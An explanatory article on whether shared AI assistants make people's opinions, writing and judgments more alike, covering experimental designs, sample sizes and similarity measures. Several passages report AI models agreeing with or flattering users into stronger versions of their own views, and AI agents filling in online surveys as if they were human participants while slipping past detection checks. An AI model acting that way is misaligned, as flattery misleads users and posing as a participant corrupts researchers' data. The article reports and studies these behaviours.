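# Do shared AI assistants make people's judgments converge? Experimental designs and evidence

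## What does it mean for people's judgments to converge?

Judgments converge when the differences between people's answers shrink. In research on artificial intelligence, *convergence* has a narrower meaning, which is that people's answers differ less than they would have if nobody had consulted an AI assistant. The assistants are large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions, draft a letter or suggest a diagnosis. A handful of systems account for most of the use. ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users by 2026, according to figures cited in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Many people therefore ask the same system similar questions, each of them separately. A *shared assistant* is one model, or several that give nearly the same answers, used in this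 way. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists are trying to establish whether shared assistants make opinions, writing and professional judgments more alike, and whether that would be a problem.

### Ten guesses about a border

Suppose ten people guess the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, which is 734 kilometres. Alone, they guess 150, 200, 300, 350, 500, 700, 900, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,500. All ten then ask the same assistant, which answers 500, and each person moves their guess halfway to 500. The last column of the table shows the result if the assistant had answered 734 instead.

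| Kilometres | Alone | Assistant answers 500 | Assistant answers 734 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest guess | 150 and 1,500 | 325 and 1,000 | 442 and 1,117 |
| Average guess | 700 | 600 | 717 |
| Average person's error | 407 | 234 | 203 |

After the assistant gives the wrong answer, the ten people's guesses are closer to one another and to that answer. Eight of the ten guesses are also closer to the truth, but the group's average is further from it. The average was 34 kilometres too low and is now 134 kilometres too low, because the high guesses no longer cancel out the low ones.

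These movements can also occur separately. If the assistant only tells everyone how wide Switzerland is, without giving an answer, the wildest guesses will probably disappear and the group's guesses will move closer together. If it answers 2,000 and everyone adds 200 kilometres to their guess, all ten move toward the assistant but stay as far from one another as before.

The border question comes from an experiment that did not involve AI. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich this and five similar questions. The students worked in groups of twelve and estimated each quantity five times. Between rounds, they saw the others' estimates for some questions, either individually or as an average, and saw nothing for the rest. Only estimates near the true value earned money, so nobody gained by conforming.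 Seeing other people's estimates made the students' own estimates much more similar and increased their confidence, but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The result does not carry over directly to AI assistants, which can supply facts that nobody in the group had. But it shows that people's estimates can converge without becoming significantly more accurate, even when people are paid for accuracy.

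The distance between people's answers and the assistant's is worth measuring separately because it bears on how people reached their answers. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compares essays written by students alone, by an AI alone, and by the two together. Joint essays close to the AI's would suggest that the AI had replaced the student's thinking, and essays about halfway between the students' and the AI's would suggest blending. A cluster away from both would mean that the combination had produced something new. This scheme is useful, but distance alone can't show how a student reached an answer, because a student who weighs the AI's argument and accepts it ends up as close to the AI as one who pastes it in.

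### Wording, ideas and positions

Most of what people bring to an assistant has no numerical answer. When texts converge, it matters whether the wording, the ideas (the considerations, plots or methods that a text contains) or the writer's final position has become more alike. Two letters to a newspaper can share stock phrases but reach opposite verdicts on self-driving cars, and two voters can oppose the same tax for unrelated reasons. *Homogenization*, the usual term for convergence in writing or ideas, often covers all three kinds of similarity without distinction.

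Similar wording and similar methods are unusually easy to tell apart in computer code. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs that contestants had published on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. Burtch compared programs within each contest by their literal text and by their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text and let a computer score how similar two texts are in content. Burtch first checked on artificial examples that the embeddings grouped programs by method and the literal measure grouped them by naming style. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the programs grew more alike in their literal text, but the variety of approaches did not change significantly. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a random seed (an arbitrary starting number) used 42, a reference to a comic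 novel.

Burtch attributes this pattern to delegation. Contestants tell the assistant which algorithm to use but let it pick the variable names and the seed, so the choices people make themselves stay varied while those they delegate drift toward a common default. The finding may therefore not hold for people who also let the assistant choose the method, or in settings that, unlike Kaggle, don't reward standing out. Even on Kaggle, contests with more AI-written comments showed a slight narrowing of approach on one of the two measures.

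People's writing can become more alike in style without changing much in meaning. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three language models polish texts that people had written. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50%, but 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to their originals, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

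Such a score can miss a lot. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models to edit student essays from 2021 and found large shifts in meaning, all in much the same direction, even when the instruction was to correct the grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since the perks did not outweigh the cons. The grammar edit kept much of the wording and still concluded that America was not ready, but the reason it gave was that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which supports the opposite conclusion.

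Ideas can also converge even when the wording varies. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) asked for hypotheses about why the stars might be vanishing one by one. People suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a cloud drifting across the galaxy, and aliens draining the stars of energy. A language model, asked repeatedly, proposed a sheet of dark matter, a sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

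As for positions, Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a language model to use as they liked. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common among the 27 people who let the model write much of the text. But these people chose to rely on it that heavily, and people without a firm view may be the most likely to do so, so the finding is at best suggestive about how the model affected their positions.

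### A property of groups

Convergence can be seen only by comparing different people's work, such as a set of essays. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgment, made a similar point about inconsistency in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*: "we cannot identify noise in a particular judgement", only in a set of them. A user who inspects only her own work will therefore find no signs of convergence, though she may well find that the work has improved.

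*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, and others could request either one story idea or up to five from GPT-4. Readers who did not know which stories had AI help rated those from the five-idea group 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories written without AI. But stories by writers with access to AI ideas were also more similar to the average of the other stories in their group. When writers could request one idea, similarity rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, about a tenth of the roughly eight-point range among the unaided stories. The stories moved 4.3 points closer to the AI's ideas, much further than they moved toward one another, plausibly because each writer received a separate idea. Doshi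 and Hauser liken this to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from accepting the help but readers as a whole get a narrower set of stories.

An assistant can raise the average quality of a set of stories while making them less varied, because quality is a property of each story and variety depends on how pairs of stories differ. Average quality rises in step with the share of writers who use the assistant, but variety depends on the mix of pairs. Ten writers form 45 pairs, and if five of them use an assistant, 10 pairs consist of two users, 10 of two non-users and 25 of one of each. Nguyen and colleagues build their model of adoption on the same logic. It implies that the first person to use an assistant may make the group *more* varied, since a story in the AI's style can be unlike everybody else's. Variety falls as pairs of users accumulate, so a pilot with a few early adopters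 could miss the effect entirely.

### Two kinds of study, two kinds of effect

Convergence is defined partly by comparison with how the same people would have answered without the assistant, which nobody can observe directly. The nearest substitute is a *randomized experiment*, in which chance decides who gets the assistant. The people who go without it are the *control group*. Because only chance separates the groups, they should be alike on average in knowledge, temperament and everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the assistant. Abdulhai and colleagues randomized access to the model but not how heavily people used it, so the 27 heavy users may have differed from the others to begin with, which makes their results hard to interpret.

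A *before-and-after study* compares records from earlier and later dates, such as news articles from before and after the release of ChatGPT. It can cover hundreds of thousands of real texts, where an experiment covers a few hundred artificial ones, but other things also change over time. Sourati and colleagues found that variation in the writing complexity of computer-science abstracts was already declining before ChatGPT appeared and declined faster afterward. This is some evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the decline, but it is weaker than evidence from random assignment would have been.

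Experiments can measure two different effects. The *access effect* is what changes when people get an assistant instead of none. Conlon and Schwardmann measured one by having 1,500 participants make decisions, some after chatting with an AI and some without. The AI narrowed the gap between people who had first leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers scatter). The *sharing effect* is what changes when people all get the same assistant instead of different ones. Measuring an access effect alone can't show whether there is a sharing effect, because ten people with ten different, well-informed advisers might also move closer together just because each had learned something true.

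Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends the story experiment by using plots from ten AI personas, each given different instructions. Writers who received these plots produced stories as varied as those of people working alone, and the paper suggests that the earlier narrowing came from giving everyone the same AI setup rather than from AI itself. That inference relies on comparing two separate experiments. Nguyen and colleagues compared a single model with a mixture in one study and also found that the mixture helped preserve variety.

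### Whether lost disagreement is a loss

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (2026), an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, is the fullest statement of the worry. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue that training a model to predict text favours whatever is frequent in the data, which overrepresent wealthy, English-speaking societies, and that later training on human ratings narrows the output further. People then adopt the models' phrasing, framing and ways of reasoning, and their texts become training data for the next models. The researchers concede that books and search engines also spread uniform content, but argue that readers still had to work that material into their own thinking, whereas a language model delivers the finished reasoning. They fear a loss of *cognitive diversity*, the variety in how people express themselves,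 see an issue and solve problems. They cite research in which groups of people who reason differently outperform groups of the most able individuals, but grant that too much variety makes coordination and communication harder.

Much of their evidence, however, concerns what models write, not what people think after using them. In one test, GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, answered questionnaires about values a thousand times, and its answers varied far less than those of human respondents. Burtch objects to drawing conclusions about people from such results. Uniform output could plausibly make human work uniform, but users may rephrase, reject or rework what they get. Some of the article's evidence does concern people. In one experiment, writers' opinions shifted toward those of their AI co-writer, which the experimenters had built to be opinionated.

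On the opposing view, much disagreement is not worth preserving. Two doctors give different diagnoses to identical patients. Two judges in the same courthouse give different sentences for the same crime, or one judge decides differently in the morning and the afternoon. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use the title word for variability in judgments that should be identical, and they hold it responsible for errors in medicine, law, public health and other fields. A tool that brought the two judges' sentences together would be fairer to a defendant who happened to draw the harsher judge. Some convergence on assistants does seem to remove error. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the AI also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on the tasks with correct answers. Convergence in politics is harder to assess, because moderate positions are not necessarily correct.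 In his *Financial Times* column *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch reports that all the chatbots he tested nudge people away from the most extreme positions, and he presents this as a counterweight to social media.

The two camps are largely talking about different judgments. By definition, variation is noise only where answers should be identical, as with sentences for the same crime. Short stories should differ, and so should views on a tax among people who want different things from government, so the case against noise doesn't answer someone who misses variety in those.

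The conflict over whether convergence is desirable arises mainly on questions that have one right answer nobody yet knows, such as a difficult diagnosis or a forecast. Errors on these questions include *bias*, which people share, and *noise*, which varies from person to person. In an example Sibony gave McKinsey Quarterly, everyone underestimates how long a kitchen renovation will take, which is bias, and no two people give the same estimate, which is noise. A shared assistant can remove the noise but leave the bias in place, or introduce a bias of its own. If it recommends prison sentences two years too long and every judge follows it, the sentences will be consistent, but every defendant will serve two years too many, and the disagreement that might have alerted someone to the error will be gone. Lorenz and colleagues observed a mild version of this in their student groups. As the estimates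 drew together, the true value ended up nearer the edge of their range, so the cluster would have misled an outsider who used it as a guide.

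## How can an experiment isolate the effect of everyone using the same assistant?

The usual experiment gives some participants an assistant and the rest nothing. This measures the effect of having an assistant, but not the effect of everyone having the same one. To measure the second effect, an experimenter also needs a group in which each person consults a different assistant.

The ten guesses about the border between Switzerland and Italy show how far the two effects can differ. Unaided, the guesses had a standard deviation of 456 kilometres. When all ten people moved halfway toward the same answer, the standard deviation halved to 228. Suppose instead that each person asks a different assistant, and that the assistants' answers have a standard deviation of 200 kilometres. If people still move halfway, the standard deviation of their guesses will be about 249. An experiment without this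 last group would show a fall of 228 kilometres, and a reader could easily attribute all of it to the shared assistant, even though 207 of those kilometres would have disappeared with ten different assistants.

In symbols, let σ be the standard deviation of the unaided answers, τ that of the assistants' answers, and *w* the share of the distance that people move toward the answer they get. Random assignment makes a person's own guess unrelated to the assistant she receives, so the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) simply add:

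- same assistant for all: variance = (1 − *w*)²σ²
- different assistants: variance = (1 − *w*)²σ² + *w*²τ²

The sharing effect is the missing *w*²τ² term. It is zero if people ignore their assistants or if the assistants all give the same answer. Using ten brands of assistant that all answer 500 is equivalent to using one, so it is worth checking how much the assistants' answers differ before recruiting participants.

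If many groups of ten each share a different assistant, the variation missing within the groups appears as differences between their averages. A person who asks a randomly chosen assistant will give the same range of answers whether or not her colleagues ask the same one. Sharing changes only how correlated their answers are, which researchers can't detect by looking at each person's answers separately.

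### Five arms

A fuller design randomly assigns each participant to one of five conditions, or *arms*: no help, a web search, one fixed text that everyone reads, one assistant that everyone consults, or a different assistant for each person.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Shared assistant against no help | Access effect, with sharing included |
| Different assistants against no help | Access effect without sharing |
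| Shared assistant against different assistants | Sharing effect |
| Shared assistant against web search | What an assistant adds to looking things up |
| Fixed text against no help | Effect of everyone reading the same information |
| Shared assistant against fixed text | Effect of the conversation |

People who search the web to answer the same question find many of the same pages, so their judgments may converge too. Comparing a web search group with the shared assistant group would test Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani's argument that language models narrow people's thinking more than search engines do. The search engine must not show AI summaries, since otherwise the search group would also be getting answers from an AI.

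The fixed text gives everyone the same information without a conversation. An experimenter could produce it by asking an assistant a neutrally worded question, then show everyone the reply. If the text makes people's judgments as similar as the assistant does, the conversation adds nothing to convergence. The assistant might even produce less convergence than the text, because its users see different replies. They ask different things, the wording varies partly at random, and the assistant tends to give arguments for whatever view the user already holds.

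An experiment can isolate the effect of sharing an assistant by comparing groups whose members all use the same model with groups whose members use different ones, with both arms drawing on the same pool of models. Each model in the pool serves as the shared assistant for some groups, so every participant has the same chance of getting any given model, and the arms differ only in which models the other members of a participant's group get. If everyone in one arm had an excellent model while people in the other had a mixture of good and bad ones, the mixture might produce more disagreement simply because some people got bad advice.

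When participants never see one another's work, experimenters can use a simpler design. They randomly assign individuals to models, then compare pairs of people who got the same model with pairs who got different ones. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, randomly gave each writer in their single-assistant arm either Claude or ChatGPT, so their data would allow this comparison.

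### Groups and parallel worlds

Randomizing individuals stops working once participants read each other's stories or discuss a question before answering. The standard analysis assumes that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome. *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio* (Volkmann, 2020) gives vaccination as a case where this assumption fails, because the effect of vaccinating one person depends on whether others have had the vaccine. Similarly, someone in the no-help arm who reads an AI-assisted essay has received some of the help. The experimenter then has to assign whole groups to each arm and keep the groups apart.

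The best model for such an experiment is a study that predates AI assistants, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers built a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, took part in one of two runs of about 7,000 people each. In each run, the researchers randomly assigned 20% of participants to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. They assigned the rest to eight separate *worlds*, 10% to each, where participants also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads, so the eight worlds were parallel histories of the same market.

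In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than in the independent condition, but the winning songs differed between worlds by more than chance would explain. Songs that were popular in the independent condition rarely did badly, and unpopular ones rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Someone who saw only one world would have found much agreement and might have concluded that the hits were simply the best songs.

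Each world had about 700 people, and the independent condition had about 1,400. One independent group was enough because its members did not influence one another, so any random half of it could stand in for a separate world. Salganik and colleagues split it in half 1,000 times to learn how much two groups of 700 differ by chance, then compared this with the differences between the two worlds in each of the 28 possible pairs. These pairs provide less evidence than 28 independent comparisons would, because each world appears in seven of them.

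The second run listed the songs in order of popularity, and both the concentration of downloads and the differences between worlds grew. This finding is weaker than the others because participants were not randomly assigned to the two runs. About 36% of participants were female in the first run and 74% in the second. The researchers also could not stop friends in different worlds from sharing information, so they flagged and excluded data that this might have affected.

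The music worlds diverged because early downloads, which were partly a matter of luck, influenced later ones. If every world had the same assistant, its advice would push them all in the same direction, and they might end up *more* alike than groups without an assistant. To learn whether groups are agreeing on something arbitrary, an experimenter has to change the method by giving different worlds different assistants. Each assistant also has to be used in several worlds so that the experimenter can distinguish its influence from the luck of the early answers.

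*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with parallel worlds. More than 800 people from over 40 countries read some examples and then proposed a creative use for an everyday object, such as a tire. The examples came from earlier participants in the same condition, with none, a few or many of ChatGPT's ideas mixed in. When there were many AI ideas, people's own ideas were more varied and their variety grew faster, but the ideas were no more creative. Doshi and Hauser, by contrast, found that stories became less varied. Participants here only read AI ideas and could not ask for any, so the result applies more to AI text that people come across than to an assistant they consult.

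### What participants do in each arm

An experimenter can require people to use the assistant or merely offer it. An offer is more realistic, but it dilutes the effect. Suppose the assistant cuts the standard deviation by 20% among people who use it, and half of them do. If users and non-users give the same answer on average, the standard deviation for the whole arm falls by only about 9%. Analysing only the users would bring in selection bias because they chose to use the assistant, the same problem as with the heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment. Requiring use avoids this problem but includes people who would never have chosen to use the assistant. As a compromise, Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, required writers to call on the AI once but let them ignore what it wrote.

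Random assignment also can't show when people would have sought help on their own. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore asked participants before each decision whether they wanted to use the AI. Each answer had a small chance of determining whether the participant got it, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. Otherwise, access was assigned at random. Researchers can then check whether people want AI mostly on tasks where it narrows their differences least.

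The control group can work without a chat, as Conlon and Schwardmann's did, or chat with an AI about something unrelated, such as cooking. A control group with no chat is the right comparison for measuring what changes when people start using an assistant. But chatting takes time, and people who think for longer may drop their most extreme answers even without advice. An unrelated chat equalizes the time spent and the novelty of talking to a machine, so any remaining difference comes from what the assistant wrote about the question. The unrelated chat could also tire or distract people, and running both controls would show whether it does.

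Participants paid a flat fee have little reason to do more than paste in the assistant's first suggestion. That would exaggerate convergence compared with a job in which sounding like everyone else is a disadvantage. If the task has a right answer, the experimenter can pay for accuracy. If it doesn't, the choice of reward can affect the result. Jo and Raghavan found more varied writing among AI users paid for originality than among those paid for quality. All the arms being compared therefore need the same reward.

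Most experimenters would also like to know what participants thought before they got any help, so that they can see whether people who leaned opposite ways moved closer together, and who moved. In Volkmann's simulated data, the treatment moved some people up and others down, by widely differing amounts, without changing the average or the spread. Someone comparing only the final answers would have concluded that the treatment did nothing.

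Participants' first opinions can also make the estimates more precise. Statisticians routinely use earlier data on participants to estimate a change in the average more precisely, and *Optimal Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) extends this method to changes in variance.

Asking people for a first opinion may anchor them to it. Someone who has just typed 1,500 kilometres may feel committed to that answer and move less toward the assistant's than she otherwise would, in which case the experiment understates convergence. A vaguer question probably helps. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, asked only which of two directions people were leaning. A more reliable approach is to ask a random half of each arm for a first opinion and see whether their final answers differ from the other half's.

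People whose first answers were extreme partly by chance will tend to give milder ones the second time, with or without help. The gap between groups that first leaned opposite ways can therefore shrink on its own. A before-and-after comparison within the assistant arm can't separate this shrinkage from the assistant's effect, so the no-help arm must also answer twice.

### How many people, topics and assistants

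Changes in spread usually take more participants to detect than changes in the average. By convention, experimenters aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the experiment's *power*) and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. In sample-size formulas, these standards correspond to 0.842 and 1.960, two points on the normal distribution (the bell curve), and the square of their sum is 7.85.

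*Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* gives the standard formula for detecting a difference between two averages. With arms of equal size, each arm needs 2 × 7.85 / *d*² people, where *d* is the difference measured in standard deviations. Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations therefore takes 2 × 7.85 / 0.04, or about 390 people per arm.

Researchers usually measure a difference in spread as the logarithm of the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve and each arm has *n* people, this logarithm has a sampling variance of about 1/(2(*n* − 1)) + 1/(2(*n* − 1)), which is 1/(*n* − 1). (Volkmann prints a minus sign between the two terms, which must be a misprint because arms of equal size would then have no sampling error.) A 10% fall in the standard deviation means a ratio of 0.9, whose logarithm is −0.1054. Detecting a fall of that size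 therefore takes 1 + 7.85 / 0.1054² people per arm, or about 700.

| Effect to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Average shifts by 0.2 standard deviations | 393 |
| Standard deviation falls by 20% | 159 |
| Standard deviation falls by 10% | 708 |
| Standard deviation falls by 5% | about 2,980 |

In the border example, the shared assistant halved the standard deviation, which an experiment could detect with 18 people per arm. Detecting the sharing effect, the difference between 249 and 228 kilometres, would take about 1,010 people per arm. An experiment can therefore be more than large enough to measure the access effect but have almost no chance of finding the sharing effect.

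This is a familiar problem in medicine. Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021) warn in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects Using Analysis and Meta-analysis of Differences* that a trial designed to detect a difference in averages will have little power to detect a difference in variance. They reanalysed a trial of online therapy for depression in which 210 patients completed the four-month follow-up. Symptom scores had a standard deviation of 11.2 among patients who had the therapy, 17% lower than the 13.5 among those still waiting for it. Most of the tests they tried still fell just short of statistical significance.

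The figures in the table also hold only if answers follow a bell curve. People guessing the length of a border give some wild answers, and a few of these make the standard deviation erratic. If the answers follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, detecting the 10% fall takes about 1,770 people per arm instead of 708. Of the tests of equal variance that Mills and colleagues compare, only Levene's is suited to data that depart from the bell curve. It is based on how far answers lie, on average, from the centre of their arm.

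More participants can't make up for too few topics. Suppose an assistant lowers the standard deviation of people's judgments by 10% on average, but the reduction varies across topics with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An experiment on three topics will have a standard error of at least 10/√3, or 5.8 points, even with a million participants. With thirty topics, the minimum is 1.8 points. Ashkinaze and colleagues used five objects, chosen because the software that scored creativity was most accurate on them. They call one of their findings speculative because it rests on so few objects. Conlon and Schwardmann took their thirty tasks from other researchers' earlier study, which also kept them from picking tasks that suited a particular result.

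The same reasoning applies to the number of assistants. If a thousand people consult one model and their guesses move toward 500 kilometres, the experiment measures that model's effect precisely but provides only one observation of the effect of shared assistants in general. Running thirty models with enough people for each would be expensive. A cheaper supplement is to test the models without people. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models to see whether their own chatbot was unusually likely to agree with users, and found that it was about average. Such a check can show that a model's replies are typical, but not that people would respond to the other models in the same way.

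### Participants who bring their own AI

All these calculations assume that people in the no-help arm get no help. But many experiments recruit through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people do short tasks at home for small payments and can easily open a chatbot in another browser tab.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded typing, copying and pasting while 250 people answered a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI. On the same five-minute survey, these criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers couldn't confirm who had used AI, but these limitations probably don't account for such a large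 difference. Flagged participants' answers to an open question were also more alike, with an average pairwise embedding similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for everyone else.

Secret AI use can therefore make the control group converge as well, which hides part of the assistant's effect. Suppose again that an assistant lowers the standard deviation by 10%, and that 8% of the control group secretly use it. The measured fall will be 9.3%, and the experiment will need about 820 people per arm instead of 708. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly a third on text-heavy online tasks. If a third of the control group uses AI, the measured fall is 7%, and the experiment needs about 1,490 people per arm, more than twice the original 708. Secret use can also hide the effect of sharing an assistant, because people assigned ten different assistants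 may all turn to ChatGPT in another tab.

AI can affect even participants who honestly avoid it during a study. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) use the term *spillover* for changes in people's behaviour when they are not using AI that come from having used it elsewhere or expecting to meet it in the study. If past use has made people's writing more alike, writing in the no-help arm has converged before the experiment begins. A new experiment can still measure how access affects today's participants, but it can't recover how much their writing differed before chatbots.

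Some participants may also not be people at all. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completed surveys by itself with coherent, plausible answers. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies seemed not to come from a human, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. But Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool, and Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the claims because they have no access to the tool.

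In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accuse Westwood in turn of conflating autonomous agents with people who use a chatbot to help with their answers. Two of these researchers have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is fair, and the two problems call for different defences. The distinction matters less for research on convergence, because both problems can put a language model's text into the no-help arm.

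Agents may also become more common as they get cheaper. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents take the same survey 40 times each in early 2026. Three ran on free software on a single powerful computer, so the only cost per survey was electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Free-text answers were the best way to tell agents from people.

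Some precautions against participants using AI on their own are simple. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, their checks flagged nobody, down from 8%, though the drop could be chance in so small a sample. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of the responses there were low-quality, such as "yes" to an open question. Jo and Raghavan ran their writing tasks in full screen and prevented participants from switching tabs or pasting outside text.

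Removing suspect participants after assignment is riskier because it can undo the randomization. Kumar and colleagues kept only 315 of 614 recruits in one experiment and 247 of 419 in another, where they excluded anyone who wrote fewer than 40 words for either essay. An assistant can help a half-hearted writer reach 40 words, so such a rule may keep half-hearted writers in the assistant arm but remove them from the no-help arm. The arms would then differ in more than the assistant. Screening people before assigning them to an arm avoids this.

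## Which measurements show that a group's answers have become more alike?

For numerical answers, researchers need to measure both the spread of the whole group and the gap between its subgroups. One can shrink while the other grows. For texts, most researchers score the similarity of pairs of texts and average the scores. That average can change just because people write more or fewer words.

### Spread and gap

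The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The variance is the average squared distance between each answer and the group's average. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* uses a *variance ratio*, the variance without AI divided by the variance with it, so a ratio above 1 means convergence. When the ten people guessing the length of the border halved their standard deviation, the ratio was 4. Other researchers divide the variance with AI by the variance without it, or compare standard deviations instead, so it helps to check which ratio a study reports.

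The same texts can converge on one feature and diverge on another. In that paper, GPT-5-mini rewrote 1,375 student essays, and GPT-5 scored the originals and the rewrites on several five-point scales. When the instruction was just to improve the essay, the variance ratio was 4.55 for cohesion (how well the paragraphs connect) but 0.77 for the range of viewpoints. The researchers recomputed both ratios on 10,000 random resamples of the essays (the *bootstrap*) and got 95% intervals of 3.88 to 5.45 and 0.70 to 0.85, so chance is unlikely to explain either. Cohesion scores converged mostly because the least cohesive third of the essays rose from 2.09 to 4.07, while the most cohesive third rose only from 3.49 to 4.12. No student took part in the rewriting, so these ratios describe how a model changes essays, as scored by another model.

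The gap between two subgroups is the difference between their average answers, and it can shrink while the whole group's answers spread out. Suppose half of a group rates a new tax −1 and the other half rates it +1, on a scale where 0 is neutral. If each half then splits evenly between −3 and +3, both averages become 0 and the gap disappears, even though the group's answers are more spread out than before.

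| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup averages | −2 and 2 | −1.5 and 1.5 |
| Gap | 4 | 3 |
| Standard deviation inside each subgroup | 1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the whole group | 2.24 | 2.5 |

For two subgroups of equal size, the variance of the whole group is the variance inside each subgroup plus the square of half the gap between their averages. This gives 1 + 4 = 5 without the assistant and 4 + 2.25 = 6.25 with it. The subgroups' averages are closer together with the assistant, but two people picked at random from the whole group will typically be further apart. This could happen if the assistant persuaded some people in each subgroup and flattered others into a stronger version of the view they already held.

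The spread can also fall while the gap stays the same. If an assistant gave each camp its own standard arguments, the standard deviation inside each camp might drop from 1 to 0.5 while the gap stayed at 4. The standard deviation of the whole group would then fall from 2.24 to 2.06, even though the camps would be just as far apart and would overlap less. A study of political disagreement should therefore report the gap, the spread inside each camp and the total spread.

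Researchers often express a gap in standard deviations, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, and the result depends on which standard deviation they divide by. The gap in the table fell by a quarter, but dividing each gap by its own group's standard deviation gives 1.79 and 1.2, a fall of a third. Dividing both gaps by the standard deviation of the group without the assistant keeps the fall at a quarter.

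### Scoring the similarity of texts

An embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a text, typically has several hundred entries. It works like an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, and a good embedding model points the arrows of texts with similar meanings in similar directions. The usual similarity score is the *cosine* of the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

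The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In two dimensions, for example, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their cosine is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96.

To score a whole group, researchers average the cosines of all pairs. If x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of *n* texts, each scaled to length 1, the *mean pairwise similarity* is

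H = Σ xᵢ·xⱼ / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i and j that differ.

With embeddings scaled this way, 1 − H equals their variance summed over all dimensions, so it measures spread much as a standard deviation does. Like any measure of total spread, it can't show whether two camps have moved closer together.

The score also mixes meaning with style, in proportions that depend on the embedding model. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared the output of language models on 25 dimensions and found that the models share meaning but differ in form, which embedding similarity hides. Jo and Raghavan addressed this problem by choosing eleven measures before they saw any data. Seven used different embedding models, and the other four used only the wording, for example by testing how far a computer could compress the texts, since repeated phrases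 take up less space. In their short-story experiment, stories written with and without AI were almost equally varied in wording, but the AI users' stories were more alike by most of the embedding measures, so a researcher who had picked a single measure could have reported either result.

### Counting ideas

A more direct approach is to label the idea in each text and count the different ideas. The count depends on how finely the labeller divides ideas, since "time is a thief" and "time is a pickpocket" could be one metaphor or two. It also grows with the number of people, so the groups being compared must be the same size. Finally, the count doesn't show how many people proposed each idea. For a group of 100 people, it is ten whether ten people propose each idea or 91 propose the same one and the other nine each propose a different one.

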